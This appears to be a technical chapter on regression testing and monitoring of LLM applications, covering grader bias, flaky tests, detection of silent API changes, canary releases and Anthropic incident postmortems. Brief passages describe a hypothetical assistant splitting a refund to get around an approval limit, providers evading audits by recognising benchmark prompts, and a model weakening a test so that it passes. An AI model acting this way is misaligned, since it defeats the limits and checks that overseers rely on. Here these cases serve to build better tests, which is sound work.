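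Developers can no longer safely assume that graders favour long answers, despite their earlier reputation for it. In the same experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five 2026 models penalised the better answer when it contained padding. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in 21 graders on one benchmark. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five graders preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. These studies define length bias differently, and its direction seems to depend on both the grader and the kind of extra text. A developer can check a particular grader by padding some of the assistant's own replies and grading them again.

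Tone and citations still affect recent graders. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 models often stopped choosing the better answer when it was rewritten in an emotional tone or given an invented citation. Some of these changes may be justified, because the rewrites could have made the answers less clear and the citations were fake. The effect still matters when testing a model update, because the new model may apologise more or sound more cheerful while making exactly the same refunds.

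Typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, were also less accurate when the better answer had an emotional tone. The accuracy of a typical one fell from 99% to 42%. These models did cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, and they repeated their verdicts more consistently.

*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to favour its own outputs, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it a direct threat to the validity of evaluation. Recent evidence is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found it in graders that handle images as well as text, but graders in *Judging the Judges* did not consistently prefer outputs from their own model family. If the shop moves its assistant to the model that also grades it, self-preference could raise the assistant's scores even if its answers are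 no better. A second grader from another provider, or a human check of the cases that changed, would help rule this out.

### Agreement with experts

Graders' agreement with reference labels varies by model. *Reliability without Validity* measured it on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875, GPT-5.4 scored 0.606 and GPT-4o scored 0.309.

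Agreement statistics can also hide large differences in how harshly models grade. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, but the average marks of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. A constant difference in marks doesn't affect correlation, so a developer who chose a grader by correlation would miss it, even though it affects which essays pass a fixed threshold. On four sets of English essays, the best models' correlations with one trained rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for a second trained rater.

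Averaging several scores from the same model made the result more consistent but not more accurate. Scoring each criterion in a separate call helped more. When a model scored all the criteria in one call, its overall judgement of the output tended to influence every score, and separate calls roughly halved the resulting overlap between scores.

### When the grader is updated

A new version of the grader can change the scores even if the outputs stay the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift in severity in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same essays 133 points less on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave them 125 points more than Nova Lite. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also found that a newer or larger grader isn't always more accurate.

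Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a grader's score for an output x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is the grader's assessment of x on each criterion, w is the weight it gives each criterion, b is its general leniency, and g turns the result into a score. An update can change each part, and the remedies differ:

- If only b changes, all scores move in the same direction and the developer can recalibrate them.
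- If w changes, some outputs swap places. No conversion of the old scores can reproduce the new order, so the developer has to grade the old outputs again.
- If g becomes nearly flat, almost every output gets the same score and the new grader is useless for that task.

When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a grader of research proposals, it gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, even though its written comments still addressed each proposal individually. It is hard to predict whether a new version will grade more leniently or more strictly. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

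### When people change the criteria

The human standard for grading can also change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced EvalGen, a tool that writes candidate graders and code checks, asks a person to grade some outputs, and keeps the candidates that agree best with that person's grades. In a qualitative study, users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs changed their criteria, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Some criteria also depended on the particular outputs they had seen. Product teams interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) likewise started from ideas they called "fluffy" and refined them as they went.

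In the shop, staff might accept every version of "your refund is on its way" until they read one that promises the money by tomorrow. They then add a rule against promising dates and have to review the outputs they labeled under the old standard. A model update makes such changes more likely, because a new model behaves in ways that nobody had thought to write a rule about. Changing the criteria also changes the grader, even if it still uses the same model.

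### The regrading check

Before comparing two versions of the assistant, the developer should score the old version's saved outputs with the current grader. Suppose the old assistant passed 88% of its cases in spring. In autumn, the shop tests a new assistant with a new grader:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant's saved outputs | 88% | 80% |
| New assistant's outputs | not graded | 82% |

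When the same grader scores both assistants, the new one is two points ahead. The apparent six-point drop from 88% to 82% came from a stricter grader. The shop can make this comparison even if the provider has retired the old grader, but only if the shop saved everything the grader needs, including the replies, order records and actions.

The saved set should include outputs that people have labelled, because regrading alone shows that the two graders differ but not which is closer to the human standard. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 grader calls on a varied set before switching graders.

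*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns the check into a continuous monitor. The current grader rescores a fixed set of human-labeled items at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect those items, so a shift in their scores suggests that the grader has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the monitor attributed the change to the grader in all 60 trials. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of trials in which nothing had changed.

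The new assistant's two-point lead may still come from the new grader making different errors on the two assistants' outputs. The shop should have people label a sample of each assistant's outputs before it treats the lead as real.

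## Managing flaky tests

A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the program. Such tests are common in conventional software, where a test may, for example, assume that a database returns rows in a fixed order, or end before a background task has finished. They cause the most trouble in *continuous integration*, where a server tests every code change automatically and blocks the change if a test fails. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Google that flaky failures broke 3.5% of its continuous integration runs.

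Developers usually rerun a flaky test, mark it so that the test framework reruns it automatically, repair it, or put it in *quarantine*, where its failures no longer block changes. In doing so, they mostly assume that the variation in results is a fault in the test. But when a test calls a live model, the variation may be the behaviour the developer wants to measure.

### Passing on any attempt

*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) reports that the most common response to a flaky test is to rerun it several times and accept a single pass. Teams do this because even small failure rates make a large suite fail often. If a suite has 100 independent tests and each passes 99% of the time, the suite passes 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. Allowing each test up to three attempts raises that to 99.99%.

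But retries also hide regressions. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| True pass rate | Any of 3 attempts | At least 2 of 3 | Any of 6 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.993 | 1.0000 |
| 0.70 | 0.973 | 0.784 | 0.9993 |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.984 |

If the pass rate per attempt for the cracked-kettle case falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the assistant fails six times as often, but the pass rate of a test that allows three attempts falls by less than three percentage points. If the pass rate per attempt falls from 0.99 to 0.90 for every test in a suite of 100, the suite still passes about 90% of the time with three attempts per test.

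The column for six attempts matches the Chromium browser's rule, under which the test server reruns a failed test up to five times. A case that the assistant gets wrong half the time would pass in 98% of builds under this rule. Requiring two passes out of three hides fewer failures. Developers can set this requirement with a pytest plug-in that takes a maximum number of runs and a minimum number of passes. By default, the plug-in reruns a failed test once and accepts one pass.

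### Real faults in flaky tests

*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examined 10,000 Chromium builds with 1.8 million test failures. It counted a failure as a real fault if every rerun also failed, and as flaky if a rerun passed. Tests that had been flaky at some point revealed more than a third of the real faults, so a team that ignored known flaky tests would have missed many regressions.

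They also tried machine-learning tools that use the words in a test's code to predict whether it is flaky. When these tools labelled a test flaky, they were right 99.2% of the time, yet they mislabelled 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky. Both figures are possible because flaky failures vastly outnumber real ones. Retraining the tools to classify individual failures instead of tests reduced that share to 20.3%, but the researchers still considered the results too poor to use.

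The study may also understate the problem, because it treats any later pass as evidence that the program works. A bug that appears in half of all runs would usually count as flakiness. This matters more for programs that call a model, where a regression often raises a case's failure rate without making it fail every time.

### Flaky tests in machine-learning projects

Developers of machine-learning libraries have dealt with random results for years. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, searched 345 projects and found 75 bug reports and code changes about flaky tests, in 20 of the projects. In 45 of the 75, the cause was randomness in the algorithm itself, such as random choices during training. Developers responded as follows, with two fixes in four of the cases:

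| Fix | Number |
|---|---|
| Adjust the threshold in the assertion | 15 |
| Repair the test | 13 |
| Fix the random seed | 12 |
| Remove or disable the test | 10 |
| Mark the test as flaky | 10 |
| Repair the program | 9 |
| Change test settings, such as the number of training steps | 8 |
| Other | 2 |

Developers repaired the program in only nine cases. In one, the GPyTorch library mishandled invalid numbers in a calculation, which made its test fail only occasionally. Rerunning that test would have hidden the bug. Fixing the seed can also hide bugs, because the test then uses the same random numbers every time.

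CleverHans, a library for attacking machine-learning models, provides a typical example of a threshold change. One test required a measured accuracy below 0.06, but the accuracy occasionally exceeded that, so the developers raised the limit to 0.07.

Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021), in *FLEX*, present a tool that chooses such limits statistically. It runs the test at least 100 times and fits a curve to the most extreme results. If the measured value is X and the results above some level T fall off exponentially, the probability of exceeding a new limit b is

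P(X > b) = P(X > T) × e^(−(b − T)/σ),

where σ describes how slowly the results fall off. FLEX picks b to make this probability acceptably small. One test of a sampling algorithm required an error below 0.1 and failed in 17 of 500 runs. FLEX proposed a limit of 0.2, at which about 99.9% of runs would pass, and a million further runs confirmed the estimate.

FLEX proposed fixes for 28 of 35 flaky tests, including reruns for nine. The researchers submitted 19 fixes, and by publication the developers had accepted nine and rejected six. FLEX assumes that the program is correct, but some of the rejections involved bugs in the program. A test in Microsoft's Hummingbird library allowed two results to differ by about 0.00001, and FLEX calculated that the limit would have to rise to about 3.27. The developers concluded that the program had a bug. For Gensim, a text-analysis library, FLEX recommended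 reruns, but the failures came from a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of parallel tasks.

### False alarms against missed faults

Developers who want to avoid flaky failures often set test limits that are too loose. *FASER* (Xia, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) looked for such limits in 87 tests that had passed every trial run. Its tool uses mutation testing to measure how often each test detects artificial faults at different limits. It then picks the limit at which the test detects the most faults while at least 99% of correct runs still pass.

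One CleverHans test runs an attack meant to change a model's answers, and passes if fewer than half of the answers stay the same. With the correct program, the share that stayed the same never exceeded 0.24 in the trial runs. The limit could therefore be much lower:

| Limit | Artificial faults detected | Correct runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (original) | 77% | all trial runs |
| 0.29 (FASER's choice) | 88% | at least 99% (estimated) |
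| 0.18 | 95% | 84% (estimated) |

FASER found limits that were clearly too loose in 23 of the 87 tests. Tightening them raised the average share of faults detected from 36% to 52%. The other 64 tests had little room for improvement. Ten of the tightened tests, run 10,000 times each, passed 99.88% of the time on average. At that rate, 100 independent tests would all pass in only about 89% of runs.

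The shop faces the same choice when it sets a minimum number of passes. The earlier test requires 43 passes in 50 runs, and developers annoyed by false alarms may lower the requirement to 40. At a true pass rate of 90%, the false alarm rate then drops from 12% to about 1%, but the chance of missing a fall to 80% rises from 19% to 58%. Reducing both errors requires more runs or less variable behaviour.

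Repairs can weaken a test in the same way. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Uber that sometimes ended before a background task had called a mocked function. A model given only the test code changed the test to make the call optional. This removed the flakiness, but the test could no longer detect a missing call. The better fix made the test wait for the task to finish.

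### Finding the cause

Most research on flaky tests concerns conventional programs and machine-learning libraries, not programs that call language models. Bhardwaj argues that the usual approach has to be reversed for agents, because variation is a feature of the system under test. The model's replies do vary in this way, but a test of the support assistant can also be flaky for the same reasons as a test of conventional software. Huo and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for managing variation across prompts, models, tools, memory and the environment.

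A developer can separate the main causes of flaky tests by saving every attempt, including those that a retry replaces. Each record should contain the prompt, the raw reply or error, the tool results, the model identifier and the pass or fail result.

| What the record shows | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No reply arrived because of a timeout, rate limit or server error | Network or provider | Retry, and count these errors separately |
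| The first prompt differs between attempts | Harness or test data | Fix the code or the data |
| The same saved reply passes on some replays and fails on others | Harness or grader | Repair whichever one varies |
| The prompt is the same, but only some replies are acceptable | Model | Run a statistical test |

If a test fails every time it replays a saved reply, someone has to check whether the reply is wrong or the harness mishandles a good one. Developers shouldn't assume the model is at fault, since Xiong and colleagues found that existing tests miss most artificial faults in the code that handles model replies.

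Network errors can also be a sign of a model change. If a new model writes longer replies, more requests will time out. Recording each timeout with the model identifier would show that the increase began with the new model, whereas silent retries would only make the test take longer.

### Pass rates over time

*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that flakiness is not a fixed property of a test's code, and that it is more useful to estimate how likely a test is to fail in its environment. Saved test attempts provide the data for this estimate. Haben and colleagues cite a scoring service at Apple that ranks tests by measures such as how often their results change between versions. The service helped Apple reduce flakiness by 44% with less than a 1% loss in fault detection.

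Suppose the shop tests the kettle case in 20 builds a day, or 140 a week, and allows up to three attempts per build. If the pass rate falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the number of first attempts that fail rises from about seven a week to about 42. If the shop records only the final result, it sees failures rise from almost none to about four a week.

The pass rate should come from first attempts only. Including retries gives too much weight to difficult cases, because they get more attempts. For example, if half the cases always pass and the other half pass 50% of the time, the first-attempt pass rate is 75%. With up to two retries per failed case, about 68% of all attempts pass.

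Developers also need to start a new pass-rate history whenever the model, prompt or harness changes, and keep the old one for comparison. Otherwise, older results can mask a recent drop. If a case passes 95% of the time for 80 days and 70% for the next ten, its 90-day average is still 92%.

When a live test fails and the record suggests that the model caused the failure, the harness can start a new batch of runs and apply a statistical test with a threshold set in advance. The failure that triggered the batch shouldn't count towards the result, because it would bias the estimated pass rate downwards. If the result is inconclusive, the developer shouldn't keep retrying until the test passes.

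Some failures should block a release even if they are rare. Suppose a new model splits a large refund into two payments to avoid the approval limit in 10% of runs. A test that passes if any of three attempts succeeds would catch this in only one build out of 1,000. Running all three attempts and failing the build on any violation would catch it in 27% of builds. A person should then read the saved run, because later passes don't make the split refund acceptable.

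### Quarantine with an expiry date

Quarantine keeps an unreliable test from blocking unrelated work while someone investigates. The danger is that nobody does, and the test is then no more useful than one that the developers have deleted. Each quarantined test should therefore have an owner and an expiry date:

```yaml
test: refund-017
owner: Maria
quarantined: 2026-12-01
expires: 2026-12-15
suspected_cause: model
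first_attempts: 112 of 140 passed
```

The test keeps running during quarantine, so its results are still recorded. On the expiry date, it starts blocking changes again unless the owner has repaired it, replaced it with a statistical test or given a reason to remove it. Extending the quarantine should also require a reason.

A team should also check its quarantined tests before a model update. The model is often least consistent on these tests, and Ma, Yang and Kästner found that answers were more likely to get worse after an update on texts that the model answered less consistently. Leaving these tests out makes the assistant look more stable than it is.

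### When the product itself retries

A test should include retries if the product makes the same retries for customers. For example, if the shop's harness calls the model again, up to twice, when it can't parse a reply, those retries should be part of a single test run, because the customer sees only the final result.

The harness can retry after a malformed reply because it can detect one in production. It can't detect that the model has given the kettle the wrong label, because it has no reference answer to compare with. A test that retries after a wrong label gives the assistant a second attempt that it wouldn't get in production.

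Even legitimate retries can hide a decline in the model's replies. If the share of well-formed replies falls from 95% to 70%, up to three attempts still produce a well-formed reply 97.3% of the time. But the average number of model calls per message rises from 1.05 to 1.39, which makes the assistant slower and about a third more expensive. The share of messages that fail all three attempts rises from one in 8,000 to one in 37. The shop should set limits on the number of retries as well as on the final pass rate.

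These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. If a particular message gets the same malformed reply every time, retrying won't help the customer who sent it.

Retrying an action needs more care than regenerating a reply. If `issue_refund` pays the customer but the confirmation times out, a second call may pay again. The developer can test this with a fake payment service that makes the payment and then reports a timeout. The test should pass only if the customer receives exactly one refund.

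## Detecting silent changes and releasing updates in stages

A regression test can catch a change only if it runs after the change. When the shop's developers edit a prompt, the commit starts the tests automatically. A change on the provider's servers doesn't create a commit, so the shop needs other ways to detect it.

### Pinned versions, aliases and retirement

A *pinned* model name refers to one fixed version, while an *alias* refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. Developers can't always tell them apart by looking for a date, because some pinned identifiers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's, don't have one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that the company "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID".

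The behaviour of a model alias can change greatly between two tests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested OpenAI's `gpt-5-chat-latest` in October 2025 with 14 conversation openers about conspiracy theories, mania and pseudoscience, and compared the results with a benchmark run from August. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by about the same ratio. The August run was part of another project, so differences in setup may have contributed. But `chatgpt-4o-latest`, also tested in both months, behaved much the same each time.

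Pinned versions eventually expire. Kim estimates that most migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date, which suggests that many teams don't prepare. A host may also answer requests for a retired model with a different one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a notice from the host Together AI, which redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The shop can store each model's retirement date next to its name and have the build warn two months ahead, while both the old and new models are still available to test on the golden set.

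*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that teams treat a hosted model like any other software dependency and test each new version before adopting it. This works for version changes, but a provider can change much else while the pinned name stays the same.

### What a pin leaves open

Pinning a model version fixes its weights but not all the software that serves it. Anthropic says in its documentation that request routing, safety classifiers and sampling code can change and cause "minor differences", according to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The paper compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, using the same model identifier, moral dilemmas and settings. At the low reasoning setting, the average length of the model's reasoning fell from 279 characters to zero. With reasoning switched off, a bias linked to the order of the answer options fell by about half,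 although this estimate is imprecise. A bias linked to the wording of the question stayed exactly the same. The model also began refusing two questions about veterinary dilemmas. The researchers found no notice of a change and couldn't identify the cause.

A single overall score could have hidden the change, because one measure moved and another didn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports the same problem with models that the researcher deliberately fine-tuned on harmful advice, because the fine-tuning changed only particular traits.

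Default settings can also change. If the shop's request doesn't specify how much the model should reason, the provider or the client software sets the amount, and may later set it differently. The request should therefore specify every setting that matters.

Programs built on a finished product, such as a chat app or a coding agent, also depend on that product's prompts. Requests intercepted for the moral-dilemma study showed that the default configuration of Anthropic's command-line client wrapped a message in a system prompt of 17,766 characters and 30 tool declarations. In 2025, users of the chatbot Grok on X received modified system prompts in three incidents. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI and its staff blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A test should therefore use the same route to the model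 as the product does. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour when it tested ChatGPT-4o through the programming interface as in the chat app.

### Comparing two samples of replies

A developer can look for hidden changes by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the replies. Sampled replies vary even without a change, so the developer needs a *two-sample test*, which checks whether the old and new replies could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one for hosted language models in *Model Equality Testing*.

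Their test measures the similarity of two replies, k(y, y′), by counting the positions at which both have the same token. It then compares similarity within each sample with similarity between the samples:

D = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

The test compares only replies to the same prompt. Suppose replies are 50 tokens long, and two old replies match at 30 positions on average, as do two new replies. If an old and a new reply also match at 30 positions on average, D = 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If they match at only 26, D = 8.

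To find out whether 8 is unusually large, the developer can run a *permutation test* by repeatedly shuffling the pooled replies into two random groups and recalculating D. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a value of 8 or more, the p-value is about 0.004. The test needs no reference answers, so the prompts can resemble the shop's own work.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on five open models with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt. They altered each model by storing its weights less precisely or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%, but its power was much lower for the mildest reduction in precision. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were code and the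 test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

They then audited 31 endpoints, the addresses through which companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced output detectably different from that of Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of Azure's and Together AI's passed. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and say that no audited provider saw the results before publication. Each audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

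### Cheaper probes

Hourly monitoring needs a cheaper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the prompt "x" and requests one output token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and uses a permutation test to compare the averages.

On 290 altered versions of five small models, the method scored 0.915, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. The test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670, partly because many of the alterations, such as a single step of fine-tuning, were much smaller than those it was designed to find. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year with log probabilities and $146 with the older test. However, only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a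 gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. None of the providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only the first token of a reply. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token. Near-ties make exact assertions unreliable, but they help here because a tiny change in the model can break the tie. At a temperature of 1, raising one token's score by 0.01 changes a 50:50 split only to about 50.2:49.8. At a temperature of 0.01, the same increase changes it to about 73:27.

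To find border inputs, the method sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different first tokens. It samples five of them 50 times each for reference, then three times each at every check. If two tokens are exactly tied, three samples will all be the same in a quarter of cases, so identical samples from one border input aren't enough to show that anything has changed. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all five give identical samples in the same check is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

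The method scored 0.9 in tests on altered models, and hourly checks cost about two dollars a year. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, including the Mistral redirect. In a larger search, they found border inputs on only 78% of the endpoints, so the method doesn't work everywhere.

Developers who use an open model can also compare the provider's replies with those from a copy they run themselves. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one reply per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from the local copy. It then ranks the provider's reply among the local ones by its probability under the local copy, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. If the provider runs the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread across prompts. A dishonest provider could try to evade audits by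 recognising benchmark questions or mixing in replies from the correct model, two tactics that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers.

### When an alarm is not a regression

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise more than one a day on average, even if nothing changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the results of successive checks into a running measure of evidence, which can be examined after every check, much as in Wald's test. Each check uses 800 short requests. The system detected most planted changes at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

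A real change may also be harmless. In December 2025, the monitoring system reported a change on one of Parasail's endpoints, and the provider confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. On another provider's endpoint, nearly every check in November triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's creator triggered none. In the log-probability study, one detected change altered how an endpoint displayed tokens but not their probabilities.

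Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints correlated only moderately (R² = 0.392) with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the shop's refunds have got worse. After an alarm, the shop should check that the change persists, rerun its golden set and look at each slice. If the results are no worse, it can record a new baseline.

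A probe that checks only the first token can also miss a real change, such as one that makes replies end sooner. Probes sent directly to the model don't test the shop's prompt, tools or parser, so the shop should run a small set of cases through the whole assistant every day.

### Shadow runs, canaries and rollback

When the shop chooses to change models, it can test the new one on real traffic. In a *shadow run*, the program sends each customer's message to both models, but the customer sees only the old model's reply. The new model can look up orders, but its calls to `issue_refund` have to go to a stand-in so that the shop doesn't pay the same refund twice.

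A shadow run includes kinds of messages that the golden set lacks, and it gives two results for every message, one from the old assistant and one from the new. It works best for the first reply in a conversation, because customers see only the old assistant's replies. If the old assistant asks for a photograph and the new one offers a refund, the customer's next message will respond to the request for a photograph. For the same reason, a shadow run can't show how customers would react to the new assistant's replies.

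A *canary release* gives the new version to a small share of customers, perhaps 5%, and increases the share if the results are acceptable. Each customer should stay on one version, so that the assistant doesn't change halfway through a conversation. The shop should compare the two versions over the same days, because a late delivery from the warehouse may increase complaints about both. GrowthBook, which sells testing software, warns that teams traditionally watch a canary release for crashes, server errors and slow responses, and that these measures can all look normal while the quality of the output falls.

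Detecting small differences takes a lot of traffic. Suppose 1.0% of conversations lead to a complaint and the shop wants to detect a rise to 1.3%. With a two-sided error rate of 5% and a power of 80%, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.013 × 0.987) / 0.003² ≈ 19,800

conversations. If the shop has 2,000 conversations a day and splits them equally, this takes about 20 days. With a 5% canary, the larger comparison group reduces the number of canary conversations needed to about 11,600, but at 100 a day, collecting them takes almost four months.

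The shop can detect larger changes much sooner. If `decide` rejects proposals in 1% of conversations with the old model and 6% with the new one, about 180 canary conversations are enough to detect the increase, which takes two days. The shop can use a small canary to catch serious failures and an equal split to measure small ones. Customers also won't complain about errors they like, such as an overpayment or the flattery that followed an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

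The shop should decide before the release which results will trigger a *rollback*, a return to the old version. One payment to the wrong customer might be enough, while a rise in complaints should first pass a statistical test. The shop should restore the old model, prompt, settings and parser together, since the old model may work badly with a prompt written for the new one. A rollback doesn't recover refunds the assistant has already paid. The shop can't roll back at all if the provider has retired the old model or changed the servers behind it, so it also needs a second model it has already tested, or staff who can take over. GitLab's handbook describes a review for such decisions that includes a comparison with the production model, legal approval and a go/no-go decision.

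### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

Claude's replies got worse in August and September 2025, though Anthropic had not released new versions of the affected models. The company's report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), attributes the decline to three faults in its servers.

The first fault began on August 5, when the company's routing software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished deploying the fix two weeks later.

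This routing fault was hard to detect with a conventional test suite. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the fault would initially have lowered the pass rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same kind of server as the first message, so testing many messages from one conversation would have given little more information than testing the first.

On August 25, a configuration error on one type of processor began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2 and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) quotes an Anthropic notice about Opus 4.1, which gave worse responses for 56.5 hours until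 the company rolled back an update to its serving software.

The third fault came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Under some conditions, a bug in the compiler, which translates the program for the processor, made the shortcut drop the most probable token. Engineers had removed a December 2024 workaround that hid the bug, because they believed they had fixed the cause. The bug could appear or disappear depending on the batch size or whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt might fail once and then work. Anthropic rolled back the affected models and replaced the shortcut with an exact but slightly slower calculation.

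Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics didn't show the decline users reported. McAllister says the evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three overlapping faults produced contradictory complaints, which the company had no clear way to connect with recent changes to its servers.

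Users' reports did much to expose the faults. Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on production systems. A test on a separate server could not have found the routing fault.

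### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems this time to the product, not to the models or their API. A team that monitored only the API would have found nothing wrong.

On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its internal tests had detected a slight loss of quality along with much shorter waits, and the company accepted that tradeoff, but users disagreed. The company first made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default, and on April 7 it made high the default again.

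On March 26, Anthropic released a change to make old sessions faster to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the fault. The fault occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. After users reported the symptoms, engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

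Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time prompting in sessions that have been idle than in new ones, so such sessions may not be rare. A test with a mocked model could probably have caught the fault by moving the clock forward an hour, sending three more messages, and checking that the last request still contained the reasoning from the first reply after the pause. With only two messages, the faulty version would pass because it keeps the latest reasoning block.

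The third change was a new instruction in the system prompt, released on April 16 together with Claude Opus 4.7. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally to 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

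Drops of this size are easy to miss. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 60% to 57% takes about 4,200 independent runs per version at the error rates used for the complaints. The complaints at first looked like normal variation because each of the three changes affected different users at different times.

Users' records also contained evidence of the decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing code towards editing first. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes. A fingerprint like AgentAssay's, which records how often an agent uses each tool, might have shown this change in tool use.

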